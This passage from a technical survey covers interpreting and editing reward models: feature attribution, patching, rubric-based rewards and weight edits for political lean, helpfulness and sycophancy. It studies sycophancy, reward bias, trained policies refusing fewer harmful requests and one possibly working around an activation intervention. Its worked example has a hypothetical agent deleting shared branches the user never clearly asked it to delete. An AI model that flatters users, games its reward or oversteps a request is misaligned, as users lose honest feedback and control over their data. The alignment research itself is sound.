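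Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other parts can compensate for a change in a late layer, but no later part can recover what an early layer loses. This doesn't explain the result for the last feed-forward part, because only a normalisation step comes between it and the score. That result may instead come from how the library handles responses of unequal length. The library copies activations position by position up to the length of the shorter response, but the model computes its score at the final token. If the preferred response is longer, the patch never reaches that token, so changing the last part has no effect, regardless of what that part contributes to the score.

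The first part's large effect should also be interpreted cautiously, because at 30.31 points it is almost five times the average difference between preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness category. The patched network was probably in a state that no real response would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this known weakness of patching. The correlations are also rough, because Nadaf patched only one pair per category in each model. They still give developers good reason not to treat a large contribution as proof of a large causal effect.

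### Reading the data before training

Features can also help developers anticipate what a policy will learn from preference data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, an open preference dataset, and trained policies on it with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, so their autoencoder reads activations in the policy's starting model.

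The method compares which features are active on the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. It groups features that tend to occur together, because one feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour. It then looks for kinds of data in which the labels favour or disfavour a group. The researchers then trained the policy and measured how its responses changed. Predictions about features across the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. Predictions about behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

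This goes further than the work of Movva and colleagues, whose features predicted people's choices, by checking what a policy learns from those choices. One prediction was that Dolci would teach models to comply with unsafe requests. After training, the policy did refuse fewer harmful requests.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent such lessons. If the reward is a sum of separate concepts, developers can subtract an unwanted one:

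new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

A response that earns 1.2 points for flattery alone would earn nothing at λ = 1 if the concept score measured the flattery exactly. The researchers call this method reward shaping. They also tried removing the examples or tokens that teach the unwanted behaviour, and changing the policy's activations during training. A fourth method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the behaviour to the training prompt. Training then puts less pressure on the policy to learn the behaviour as a general tendency, and the developers remove the request afterwards.

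Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Changing activations was less reliable. When the researchers pushed activations towards refusal on the chosen responses, the refusal direction had less effect in the trained policy. They think the policy may have learned to work around the intervention.

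The subtraction assumes that concepts are independent, but many are not. When the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, others such as tables and emojis also became less common. Autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects but reduced the targeted habits less. The researchers also targeted four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattery in answers about physics. All four declined on average, but only the decline in invented links to sensitive resources was statistically significant. General sycophancy barely changed, even when λ was high enough to harm the policy's other abilities. Dolci contained few clear examples of sycophancy, and the policy was already sycophantic before this stage of training.

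### Whether a feature's name fits its role

All these methods depend on feature names, which can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. GPT-4o linked one of SARM's positively weighted features to ethical considerations and reported no clear exceptions. Yet one of the three example passages is a stock closing that invites the user to ask further questions. If the feature generally responds to such closings, a developer who raises its weight to encourage ethical answers would also reward the closings.

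Nadaf's results give a similar reason for caution. He extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs and compared them with the reward direction. In Skywork-Reward, the directions for confidence and hedging both increased the score by similar amounts, although confidence and hedging are near-opposites. The two directions may share a general component of good answers. When Nadaf instead compared confident and hedged versions of the same content, Skywork-Reward scored the confident versions lower, contrary to what the confidence direction suggested, though he tested only two pairs.

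Evidence from ordinary language models suggests that such mismatches are common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) described both what activates a feature and what changing its strength does. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features for which both were reliable. Both may still be correct, because a feature can detect one thing and cause another. But a name based only on activating passages, like the names in SARM, may not describe the feature's effects.

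In SARM, the causal link from an active feature to the score is clear. No layers lie between them, so setting an active feature to zero removes exactly its listed contribution. It is less certain which properties of the text activate the feature. Developers can check this with counterfactual tests like those in *RewardExplainer*, measuring the feature's strength on pairs of responses. For the ethics feature, one pair would add advice about privacy without a stock closing, and another would add the closing alone. Only the first change should activate the feature.

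They also need controls for properties that usually occur together. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward stretches of reasoning. Its features separated the two groups with a score of 0.79, where 1 means complete separation. An autoencoder trained without this reward-sorted data scored 0.01. Further controls showed that most of the separation reflected whether the text had the form of a completed solution, so naming the features after good reasoning would have been misleading.

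For parts deeper in a network, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with other interventions, testing on new kinds of prompt, and patching unrelated activations as a control. Nadaf's library can also flag patched activations that lie far outside the normal range. These checks take longer than reading a list of named features, and they all require access to the model's internals. People who can only query a reward model have to rely on its scores, as ARGO does.

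| Method | Access needed | Cost | What developers can edit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | Scores for chosen responses | Many scoring runs; a rubric search also needs other language models | The description, but not the reward itself | A description can fit the scores for the wrong reason |
| Attribution | Weights and activations | About 10 seconds per pair; 8–24 hours to train an autoencoder for one layer | The reward direction | A large contribution may have little causal effect |
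| Activation patching | Weights and activations | About 30 minutes per pair for all 64 parts | Nothing directly; it tests explanations | Patching can create unrealistic activations |
| SARM | Ability to train the reward model | About 40 GPU-hours for the autoencoder and 40 for the reward model | The weight of each feature | A feature may respond to more than its name suggests |
| Concept bottleneck | Ability to train the reward model | Labels for each concept | The list of concepts and their weights | Concept scores can carry hidden information |

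## Building a reward from written criteria

Developers can write the criteria for a reward first, instead of looking for words that explain a finished reward model or a dataset. An LLM judge scores each response on each criterion, and the developers set the weights by hand or fit them to recorded judgements. They then combine the weighted scores into a single reward. Before training a policy on that reward, they check how it ranks responses that were not used to fit the weights.

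### Four criteria and two agents

The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each s is a score between 0 and 1, and each w is a weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable when rubrics differ in length.

Suppose a user asks two agents to clean up old branches. Each finds two on the user's machine and eight on the shared server. Agent A deletes all ten, while Agent B deletes the two local ones and asks about the rest.

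| Criterion | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the old branches | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Deletes only what the user clearly asked for | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Asks when the target is unclear | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reports accurately what it did | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.70** | **0.60** |

With these weights, training would favour Agent A. If a developer raises the second weight from 2 to 4, Agent A's reward falls to 7/12 (0.58) and Agent B's rises to 8/12 (0.67). The rewards are equal when the weight is 3. The criteria and scores are the same in both cases, so people who disagree about the ranking can see that they disagree only about the second weight.

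### Turning a constitution into 329 items

Gaebler and colleagues built a much larger rubric from Claude's constitution. They had Claude Opus 4.7 divide the document into sections and turn the behaviours in each into rubric items, which produced 329 items in 50 subsections. About 60% concern avoiding harm or being helpful, and the rest cover subjects such as honesty, human oversight and moral judgement.

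Each item contains a quotation from the constitution, a definition of the behaviour, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. One item measures whether a clever argument can move the model towards crossing an absolute limit. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers (for example by hinting that a stronger argument might work) and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive. The score is also 0 if nobody makes such an argument.

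The researchers revised the items to meet four requirements. One is coverage, which means that the rubric includes all the behaviours that matter, even those nobody plans to adjust. If no item measured accuracy, raising the weight on another behaviour could make responses less accurate without lowering the reward. Another is coherence, which means that each item measures one behaviour. The researchers replaced an item for political balance with two items, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments. The two scores distinguish a response that argues both sides well from one that argues neither.

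Monotonicity means a higher score always indicates more of the same behaviour. For example, feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so a single scale from harsh to soft would have its best value in the middle, which no weight, positive or negative, could favour. Developers can penalise both faults by using a separate item for each.

Judgeability means the grader can score an item from the information it has. The researchers left out deliberate underperformance because a single response doesn't show what the model could have done. They also specified how to score items that don't apply, so that a plain factual answer isn't marked down for lacking criticism. To find unreliable items, they had GPT-5.4 mini score the same responses repeatedly. Other AI agents rewrote the items that produced inconsistent scores, and the researchers tested the new wording on held-out responses.

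Many of the 329 items rarely or never came up in the experiments, so the researchers kept an active set of 89. They kept an item if, in at least one experiment, its scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of responses. They also kept every item whose weight they planned to change.

Dropping items that nearly always score 0 saves money, and researchers can learn little from such items about how to weight them. But the reward then covers much less than the constitution. An item about destroying a colleague's work could miss the threshold simply because the behaviour is rare. The filter in Inverse Constitutional AI has the same weakness. Developers who care about a rare behaviour can keep its item and set the weight by hand.

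### Scoring sycophancy and discrimination

Some behaviours are hard to judge from one response. For example, praise for a poem may be flattery or may be deserved. The first version of the sycophancy item was based on features such as praising language, so it would have penalised deserved praise too.

Gaebler and colleagues therefore score sycophancy by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. A language model rewrites the user's prompt to remove any sign of what the user wants to hear, while keeping everything the task needs. The model under test answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the original. A grader then compares the two answers and records whether the answer to the original prompt moved towards the user's wishes or away from them, and how far, on a scale from 0 to 4.

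Suppose a model rates a poem 4 out of 5 when the user expresses no opinion, but 2 when the user says they dislike it. The second answer counts as sycophantic even if all its criticisms are reasonable. If the rating had moved away from the user's opinion, it would count under a separate item for performative independence, or disagreeing for show.

The test for discrimination works similarly. The rewritten prompt leaves out names, pronouns and other signs of identity that are irrelevant to the task, and the grader measures how much the substance of the answer changes. The score doesn't record which group benefits.

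A language model can also give two different answers to the same prompt, so any one comparison may reflect chance. The researchers tell the grader not to guess at causes, and rely on many comparisons to separate bias from noise. This is reasonable for estimating a weight, but a single noisy score can still lead to the wrong choice between two responses. Only three of the 89 active items use these comparisons. For the other 86, the grader sees worked examples of correct scoring.

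### Fitting weights to rankings

To estimate the weights, Gaebler and colleagues collected several candidate responses to each prompt and had a language model rank them according to the full constitution. The model picked the best response, then the best of those left, until it had ranked them all. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings, gives the probability of each pick:

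P(y is picked next) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over the responses still left)

Here r(y) is the weighted sum of the response's 89 item scores. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being ranked first. The second then has a 73% chance of being ranked above the third, so the probability of that full ranking is about 49%. Fitting finds the weights that make the recorded rankings most probable. The researchers used about 800 rankings for each of the three models they tested.

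In each case, the model to be trained did both the scoring and the ranking. If that model overrates confident answers, it may do so in both roles, and the weights could fit the rankings well without correcting the mistake.

The researchers also compared the fitted rubric reward with five black-box neural reward models. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the versions based on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B agreed with the neural models about as closely as the neural models agreed with one another. The version based on GPT-OSS 20B agreed with them less, with Spearman correlations between 0.35 and 0.45. Agreement was also lower on the other three tasks, which involved political questions, sycophancy and discrimination.

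These correlations come from the same responses that the researchers used to fit the weights, so they don't show how the reward would rank answers to new prompts. High agreement with neural reward models isn't necessarily good either, because those models can favour flattery, and a rubric that penalises flattery should rank some responses differently. The researchers therefore treat the correlations as a check that the rankings are plausible, and rely mainly on the behaviour of the trained policies.

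### Setting weights by hand

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). In the version that adds up separate scores, the researchers set the weights themselves: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the resulting rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a judge scores using rubrics written by physicians.

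The importance labels made little difference. Policies scored 37.2% when the training rubrics included them and 38.8% when they didn't. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so in this test, the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights.

If one answer is better than another on nearly every criterion, almost any positive weights will put it first. The weights determine which answer ranks first when each is better on some criteria, as with the two agents and the old branches. Medical answers may present fewer of these conflicts than agent tasks, where finishing the job often competes with staying within the request.

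Removing the pitfall criteria didn't change the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because language models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter. The wording of the criteria may also have contributed. The researchers say pitfalls are phrased positively, so that meeting one earns points, but one published example describes an answer that "does not mention" the risk of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. With a positive weight, that item would reward leaving out the warning. It isn't clear how many such items were used in training, but a person can find this error by reading the rubric.

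Fitted weights reflect actual judgements, including their faults. For example, sycophancy received a positive weight from Gemma's rankings. Gaebler and colleagues tested a compromise in which people decide whether each behaviour is desirable, which fixes the sign of its weight, and the rankings determine only the size. On the helpfulness and harm prompts, this reward agreed with the neural models nearly as closely as the unrestricted one did, so developers who already know which behaviours they want to discourage seem to lose little by using the restriction.

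### One rubric or one for each prompt

Developers can use the same criteria for every prompt, as in ArmoRM (2024), which has 19 objectives, or write new ones for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, with equal weights. The general criteria worked less well than rubrics written for each question because they didn't cover what particular questions required.

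They also tested how much the rubrics depended on reference answers, which are good answers written by experts or stronger models. In this experiment, a judge read each response, with or without a rubric, and gave it one overall rating.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
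| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Much of a good rubric's benefit may therefore come from the knowledge in the reference answer. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did about as well as those written by people.

These scores probably overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards in training and judged the policies on HealthBench. A policy could have learned to produce whatever GPT-4o mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less open to this problem because each question has a correct answer. The best rubric method's relative improvement over unaided ratings was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

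Separate rubrics are also harder to inspect as a whole. The medical dataset contains about 155,000 criteria for some 20,000 questions. A person can read the rubric for any one question, but nobody is likely to read them all. Changing the policy on expressing uncertainty, for example, could affect thousands of rubrics. With a fixed list like the one based on Claude's constitution, a developer can make the same change by adjusting a few weights.

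### Training a model to write the rubrics

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes time, so some researchers train a model to do it. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and ask why the preferred one is better. The model produces hard rules, which come from explicit instructions in the prompt, and principles, which describe more general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar filter.

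The researchers use the rubrics that pass to train Rubric-RM, a reward model made up of two models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses the rubric to choose between two responses. With 8 billion parameters in each model, Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 across ten benchmark scores, compared with 61.7 for the best existing judge of similar size. A majority vote over five judgements raised its average to 73.0.

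Part of this improvement comes from training. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, averaged only 57.7 when asked to write and apply a rubric. Rubrics can still help a judge without further training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 when it judged directly and 71.3 with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini. Its score rose most on precise instructions, from 13.2 to 42.5, but fell on ordinary chat, from 89.6 to 79.6. A checklist seems to help most when the user has given explicit requirements to check.

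The filter is limited because it tests each rubric on the same responses the rubric was written to explain. A rubric that rewards the preferred answer's thoroughness could pass even if people chose that answer for some other reason. Inverse Constitutional AI tests its principles across many other pairs, but a rubric for one prompt can't be tested that way. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models draft rubrics independently and keeps only the items that appear in most of the drafts. This removes one model's odd ideas but not mistakes that all the models share.

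*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which uses reinforcement learning to train both the rubric writer and the judge. Updating both at the same time makes training unstable, because each has to adapt to the other as it changes. To avoid this, Rubric-ARM first trains both on examples, then alternates between updating one and updating the other.

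A rubric is a less certain explanation of a judge's choices when the judge has been trained. Unlike ARGO's fixed judge, the judges in Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM learn from preference labels, so they might rely on the rubric's text less than a reader would assume. Developers can test this by giving the judge a rubric with reversed criteria or criteria from another prompt. If the judge's choices hardly change, the rubric has little effect on them.

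### Adding up scores or asking for a verdict

In a rubric with explicit weights, the judge scores each criterion and a formula combines the scores. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which performed best overall. They found that fixed weights offered more control but could be brittle, and they left the choice to developers.

The judge also decided how to combine the criteria in ARGO's best-fitting rubrics. A judge can account for circumstances a fixed formula misses, such as a small factual error that makes the rest of an answer useless. But the weights are then hidden, and changing a criterion's label from "important" to "essential" may change the rating a lot or not at all.

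Even when the reward is an explicit sum, developers must choose how to turn the judge's opinion into a number. With yes-or-no scoring, a judge that is 55% sure a response meets a criterion gives the same score as one that is 95% sure. Developers can use the judge's probability instead, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) argues that these probabilities tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so the score is often close to a yes or no anyway.

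A weighted sum also lets a response make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. Developers can limit this by grouping criteria and giving credit for a group only if a response meets every criterion in it. For example, the branch rubric could combine "deletes only what the user clearly asked for" and "reports accurately what it did" into one group with a weight of 4. Agent A reported accurately but deleted too much, so it would get no credit for the group and its reward would drop from 0.70 to 0.50. Agent B would still get 0.60 and would now rank first, although the total weight on those two criteria hasn't changed.

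### Scoring multi-step work

Agents often produce files, and a judge that reads only an agent's final message can't tell whether those files are correct. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025) used 219 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work involving documents, spreadsheets and charts. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, usually with 9 to 12 criteria in three stages. The first stage checks that the required files and sections exist, the second that the content is correct, and the third that the work is clear and useful.

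The rubric for a healthcare financial report, for example, gives 25 points for structure, 50 for correctness and 25 for quality. A program checks whether the revenue totals match the source (20 points), and a language model judges whether the tone is professional (10 points). Across all the tasks, programs check 670 of the 2,601 criteria and language models judge the rest.

ARCANE trains a small model, called the manager, to write such rubrics. The manager can first question a stakeholder, the person who wants the work done, though a language model played that part in these experiments. It then gives its rubric to a worker agent, GPT-5, as part of the instructions. The manager's training reward is the worker's score on the expert rubric, with deductions for resource-intensive checks and for questions. One question reduces the reward by roughly 18%, and ten reduce it by about 60%. These deductions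 determine how readily the manager asks questions, and developers can read and change them like any other weight.

The researchers tested the method on 44 new tasks. With one attempt per task, the worker's average score on the expert rubrics was 0.58 without a rubric, 0.62 with the manager's rubric and 0.70 with the expert rubric. With eight attempts, the scores were 0.58, 0.74 and 0.81. The paper is unclear about whether the eight-attempt scores belong to the output that would be selected using the manager's rubric or to the best of the eight outputs, so these scores may overstate how well the rubric works for selecting outputs.

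A separate ranking test supports the method more directly. The trained manager's rubrics scored 0.87 on a measure where 1 means the best outputs come first in the right order. Rubrics that the untrained model wrote without questioning the stakeholder scored 0.80. Rankings improved most on legal and communication tasks and got slightly worse on operational ones. The worker's weights never changed, so these results only cover rubrics used as instructions and as a way to choose between outputs. They don't show what would happen if a policy were trained on the rubrics.

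In the financial report example, every criterion concerns the finished document, so an agent could delete someone's source files while producing an excellent report and lose no points. For agents that can cause damage while they work, the rubric also needs criteria for the trace, such as which files the agent changed and whether it had permission. The programs that check ARCANE's criteria can read both intermediate and final files, so the method can support some criteria of this kind.

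### Checking the judge

A rubric makes the criteria and weights readable, but most of the scores still come from a language model that is no easier to inspect than a black-box reward model. The language model may score an answer as thorough because it is long, or as accurate because it sounds confident. Dividing the reward into criteria makes such mistakes easier to find, although it doesn't make the model itself easier to inspect. In the constitution-based rubric, the grader gives a reason with each score and is told to cite evidence from the response. The stated reason may not be what produced the score, but a person can still check whether the score is right.

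The judge's errors affect the reward in proportion to each criterion's weight. If the judge gives Agent B 0.4 instead of 0.2 for removing the old branches, Agent B's reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70, matching Agent A's. The same error on asking questions would change the reward by only 0.02. Developers with limited time should therefore check the judge on the most heavily weighted criteria first.

Scoring the same response several times shows whether a judge is consistent, and averaging the scores reduces random error. Gaebler and colleagues suggest this for sycophancy, where noisy grading could cause a reward to score the more sycophantic response higher even with a heavy penalty for sycophancy. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

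To measure accuracy, developers need examples where they know the right answer. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 medical answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model make a worse version of each. Judges of every size scored the approved answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most. But people had screened the altered answers to make sure they were clearly worse, so the test doesn't show how judges handle answers that are close in quality.

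The researchers also trained policies with four different judges. Policies scored higher with rubrics under all four, but the benefit didn't shrink steadily as the judge got larger. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With Qwen-14B, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

A judge may also favour work from models similar to itself. Masters and colleagues say they therefore chose judges from different model families than the workers, but their main experiments used GPT-5 as the worker and GPT-4.1 as the judge, both from OpenAI. They had two experts write rubrics for 20 of the tasks and found strong agreement about which criteria to include, with a Cohen's κ of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This supports the choice of criteria but doesn't show whether the judge applies them correctly.

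The surest remedy, where possible, is to replace the judge with a program. A program can count exactly how many branches an agent deleted from the shared server, but a judge or a person still has to assess whether the user meant them to be deleted.

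## Changing the weights and checking the trained model

In the branch-cleaning example, raising one weight from 2 to 4 made the reward favour Agent B over Agent A. This doesn't show whether a policy trained on the new reward would ask before deleting, or how else the policy would change. To find out, developers can train one policy on the old reward and another on the new one, keeping everything else the same.

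### Selecting answers with an edited reward

Gaebler and colleagues made this comparison with their reward based on Claude's constitution, using Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each training prompt, they prepared a pool of candidate answers. They added instructions that made the answers differ, because repeated samples from one model tend to be similar. A political question had nine candidates, which varied in how strongly they argued for each side. A poem had five, one for each rating from 1 to 5.

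The model scored every candidate on the rubric once, producing about 2.35 million item scores for Gemma alone. For each version of the reward, the researchers selected the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce it from the original prompt. Every version used the same prompts, candidates and training settings, so the trained models differed only in which answers they had learned to imitate.

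To change political lean, they used

new reward = old reward + (k/2) × σ × (right − left)

Here "right" and "left" are an answer's scores for how fully it develops conservative and liberal arguments. k sets the size of the edit, and σ is the standard deviation of the old reward across the candidates, so a given k makes a similar-sized change for each model.

Suppose σ is 1 and a question has two candidates. The first scores 2 for liberal arguments and 1 for conservative ones, and its old reward is 1.0. The second has those two scores reversed, and its old reward is 0.6. At k = 0, the first has the higher reward, so the policy learns from it. At k = 1, the first candidate's reward drops to 0.5 and the second's rises to 1.1, so the policy learns from the second instead. The switch happens at k = 0.4. A smaller k would change the rewards but not the training data for this question.

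### Political lean, helpfulness and harm

The political experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 U.S. topics, with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording. Gaebler and colleagues trained on 1,000 questions from 18 of the topics. They tested on 200 other questions from those topics and 200 from the remaining seven, which included abortion, guns and climate. The trained policies wrote new answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which was not used in the reward, rated each answer from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative).

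All three models became more conservative as k increased, on both the excluded and the familiar topics. The edits moved them across a range comparable to the spread among existing open and closed models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread.

The helpfulness experiment used harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. The researchers chose requests for which the more helpful of two answers was also the less safe one, and added a softened answer and a refusal to each pool. They then raised the weights on four helpfulness items, including one for engaging with the user's final goals, and left every weight on harm unchanged.

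The policies became more helpful and more harmful, including on categories of request excluded from training, such as psychological manipulation. Because the reward is a weighted sum, giving helpfulness more weight makes an unchanged penalty for harm count for relatively less. A developer who looked only at the edited weights could miss the increase in harm. Helpfulness and avoiding harm conflict unusually strongly in these prompts, so the same edit might do less harm on ordinary requests.

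Gaebler and colleagues also varied both edits together. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Raising helpfulness mostly preserved the order of the policies from liberal to conservative but made some more liberal, especially the versions of Gemma with strong conservative weighting.

The researchers checked general abilities with 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Scores were broadly stable across the weight settings. On IFEval, Gemma's trained versions generally scored above the original model, while Qwen's and GPT-OSS's scored below. Because this pattern appeared across the weight settings, fine-tuning is a more likely cause than any particular edit. With 200 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so these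 tests could miss a small decline.

### Turning a reward for sycophancy into a penalty

The sycophancy experiment began with a mistake in Gemma's fitted reward, which gave sycophancy a positive weight, contrary to the constitution. Qwen's rankings produced a weight near zero, and GPT-OSS's rankings produced a negative weight.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy persist in current black-box reward models, and uses labelled datasets to detect them. A developer using Gemma's rubric can find such a bias by checking the sign of one weight.

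Gaebler and colleagues corrected it with

new reward = old reward − k × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence)

If developers penalised only sycophancy, the reward could still favour answers that needlessly contradict the user. The old reward also keeps its original weight on sycophancy, so a small penalty may only offset it. If the fitted weight were +0.3, a penalty of 0.2 would leave a net weight of +0.1, which still rewards sycophancy, while a penalty of 0.5 would give a net weight of −0.2.

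The researchers measured the result by asking each policy to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. If a policy gives a poem 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, the gap is 2. They trained on poems and mathematical solutions and kept written arguments for a further test.

Larger penalties substantially reduced the average gap in all three models, including on the arguments. With the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models the researchers tested for comparison. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, which they attribute partly to noisy scoring of the candidates.

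Besides checking that the gap is small, developers should check that the ratings still distinguish good work from bad. A policy that gave every text a 3 would have no gap, but its feedback would be useless.

The correction also depends on the item measuring changes in judgement, not just courtesy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people who had described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote human replies so that they acknowledged the person's point of view more fully. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewrites scored clearly higher on common measures of social sycophancy (flattering or validating behaviour).

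In a 200-person experiment, participants rated such rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. A penalty based on these measures could therefore teach a policy to be curt without making its judgement more independent. Gaebler and colleagues' comparison with a neutral prompt avoids much of this problem because the grader ignores differences in tone.

Sign constraints, which let people choose the direction of each weight before the fitting sets its size, would also have prevented Gemma's mistake. Gaebler and colleagues repeated their steering experiments with a sign-constrained reward, leaving only the two political items unconstrained, and found similar results. But a constrained weight that would otherwise have been positive will often settle at zero, which removes the reward for sycophancy without penalizing it.

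### When biased labels have no feature to attach to

Sycophancy had its own item, so the researchers could correct its weight directly. They used gender bias to test whether a rubric can also keep out a bias that nobody corrects. Each prompt described a person and asked which of two occupations suited them better. Women held at least 90% of positions in one and at most 10% in the other. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns.

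They then added bias to the preference labels. Whenever a label went against the gender stereotype, they reversed it with probability q. Between 52% and 58% of the original labels matched the stereotype, depending on the model. At q = 1, all the labels matched it. The researchers fitted rubric rewards and five neural reward models to these labels, used each to select training answers, and fine-tuned new policies.

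GPT-OSS policies trained with the neural rewards made many more stereotypical recommendations as q increased. They also showed the bias in a different task, choosing between films that men and women had rated differently. With the rubric rewards, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little in either task. Gemma and Qwen gave similar results. The rubric rewards limited the bias with or without sign constraints, so the constraints can't be the main reason.

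For example, suppose the model recommends electrician when it doesn't know the person's gender. For both Ashley and Michael, an answer recommending electrician scores 0 on the discrimination item, and one recommending dental hygienist scores 3. Fully biased labels mark hygienist as the better answer for Ashley and electrician as the better answer for Michael. A positive weight fits Ashley's label and a negative weight fits Michael's equally well, so the best weight for the two together is zero. The item doesn't record which group benefits, so no weight on it can represent the stereotype.

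The comparison with neural rewards was somewhat uneven. The researchers fitted the rubric to 200 hiring pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments, but trained the neural models on 400 hiring pairs alone. The unaltered rankings may have helped keep the rubric's weights stable. A stricter test would use the same data for both kinds of reward.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give a more general argument, using university admissions. Suppose the labels favour men by an amount that depends only on gender. If a model predicts these labels as well as its features allow, then

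bias of the model = bias with accurate labels + (advantage in the labels × gender signal in the features)

The bias is the average difference in predicted score between male and female versions of the same application. The gender signal is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man differs between the two versions. If the features reveal nothing about gender, the signal is zero and the labels' advantage cannot carry over into the predictions.

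The researchers tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, each with an admissions score from 4 to 20. With ordinary text embeddings, the gender signal was 0.912. With accurate labels, the bias was −0.67 points, slightly against men. If biased labels add an average of one point to men's scores and subtract one from women's, men gain a 2-point advantage, and the formula predicts a bias of −0.67 + 2 × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in men's favour. The measured biases matched the predictions almost perfectly.

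A model could identify gender from the original embeddings with an AUC of 0.996, and removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender lowered this only to 0.812. The researchers replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. Predictions from these measures had almost no bias, however biased the labels were.

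Correlated features can defeat this protection. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women are more likely to have done it, labels biased against women may lead a model to give public service too little weight. Swapping the name on an application would not reveal this bias, because a man with the same record would get the same low score. Developers would also have to compare the results for men and women as groups.

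The same could happen with the constitution-based rubric. For example, if stereotypical recommendations tended to score higher on engagement with the user's goals, biased labels could increase that item's weight. A sign constraint wouldn't prevent this, because engagement is desirable and the constraint allows its weight to be positive.

Leaving out a feature is also a problem when the labels are right. If an agent's rubric has no item for staying within the request, the fitted reward can reflect how much people value this only through other items that happen to correlate with it.

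### Side effects that fixed tests miss

An edit can also fix one problem and create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted points for long answers. The average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the length penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

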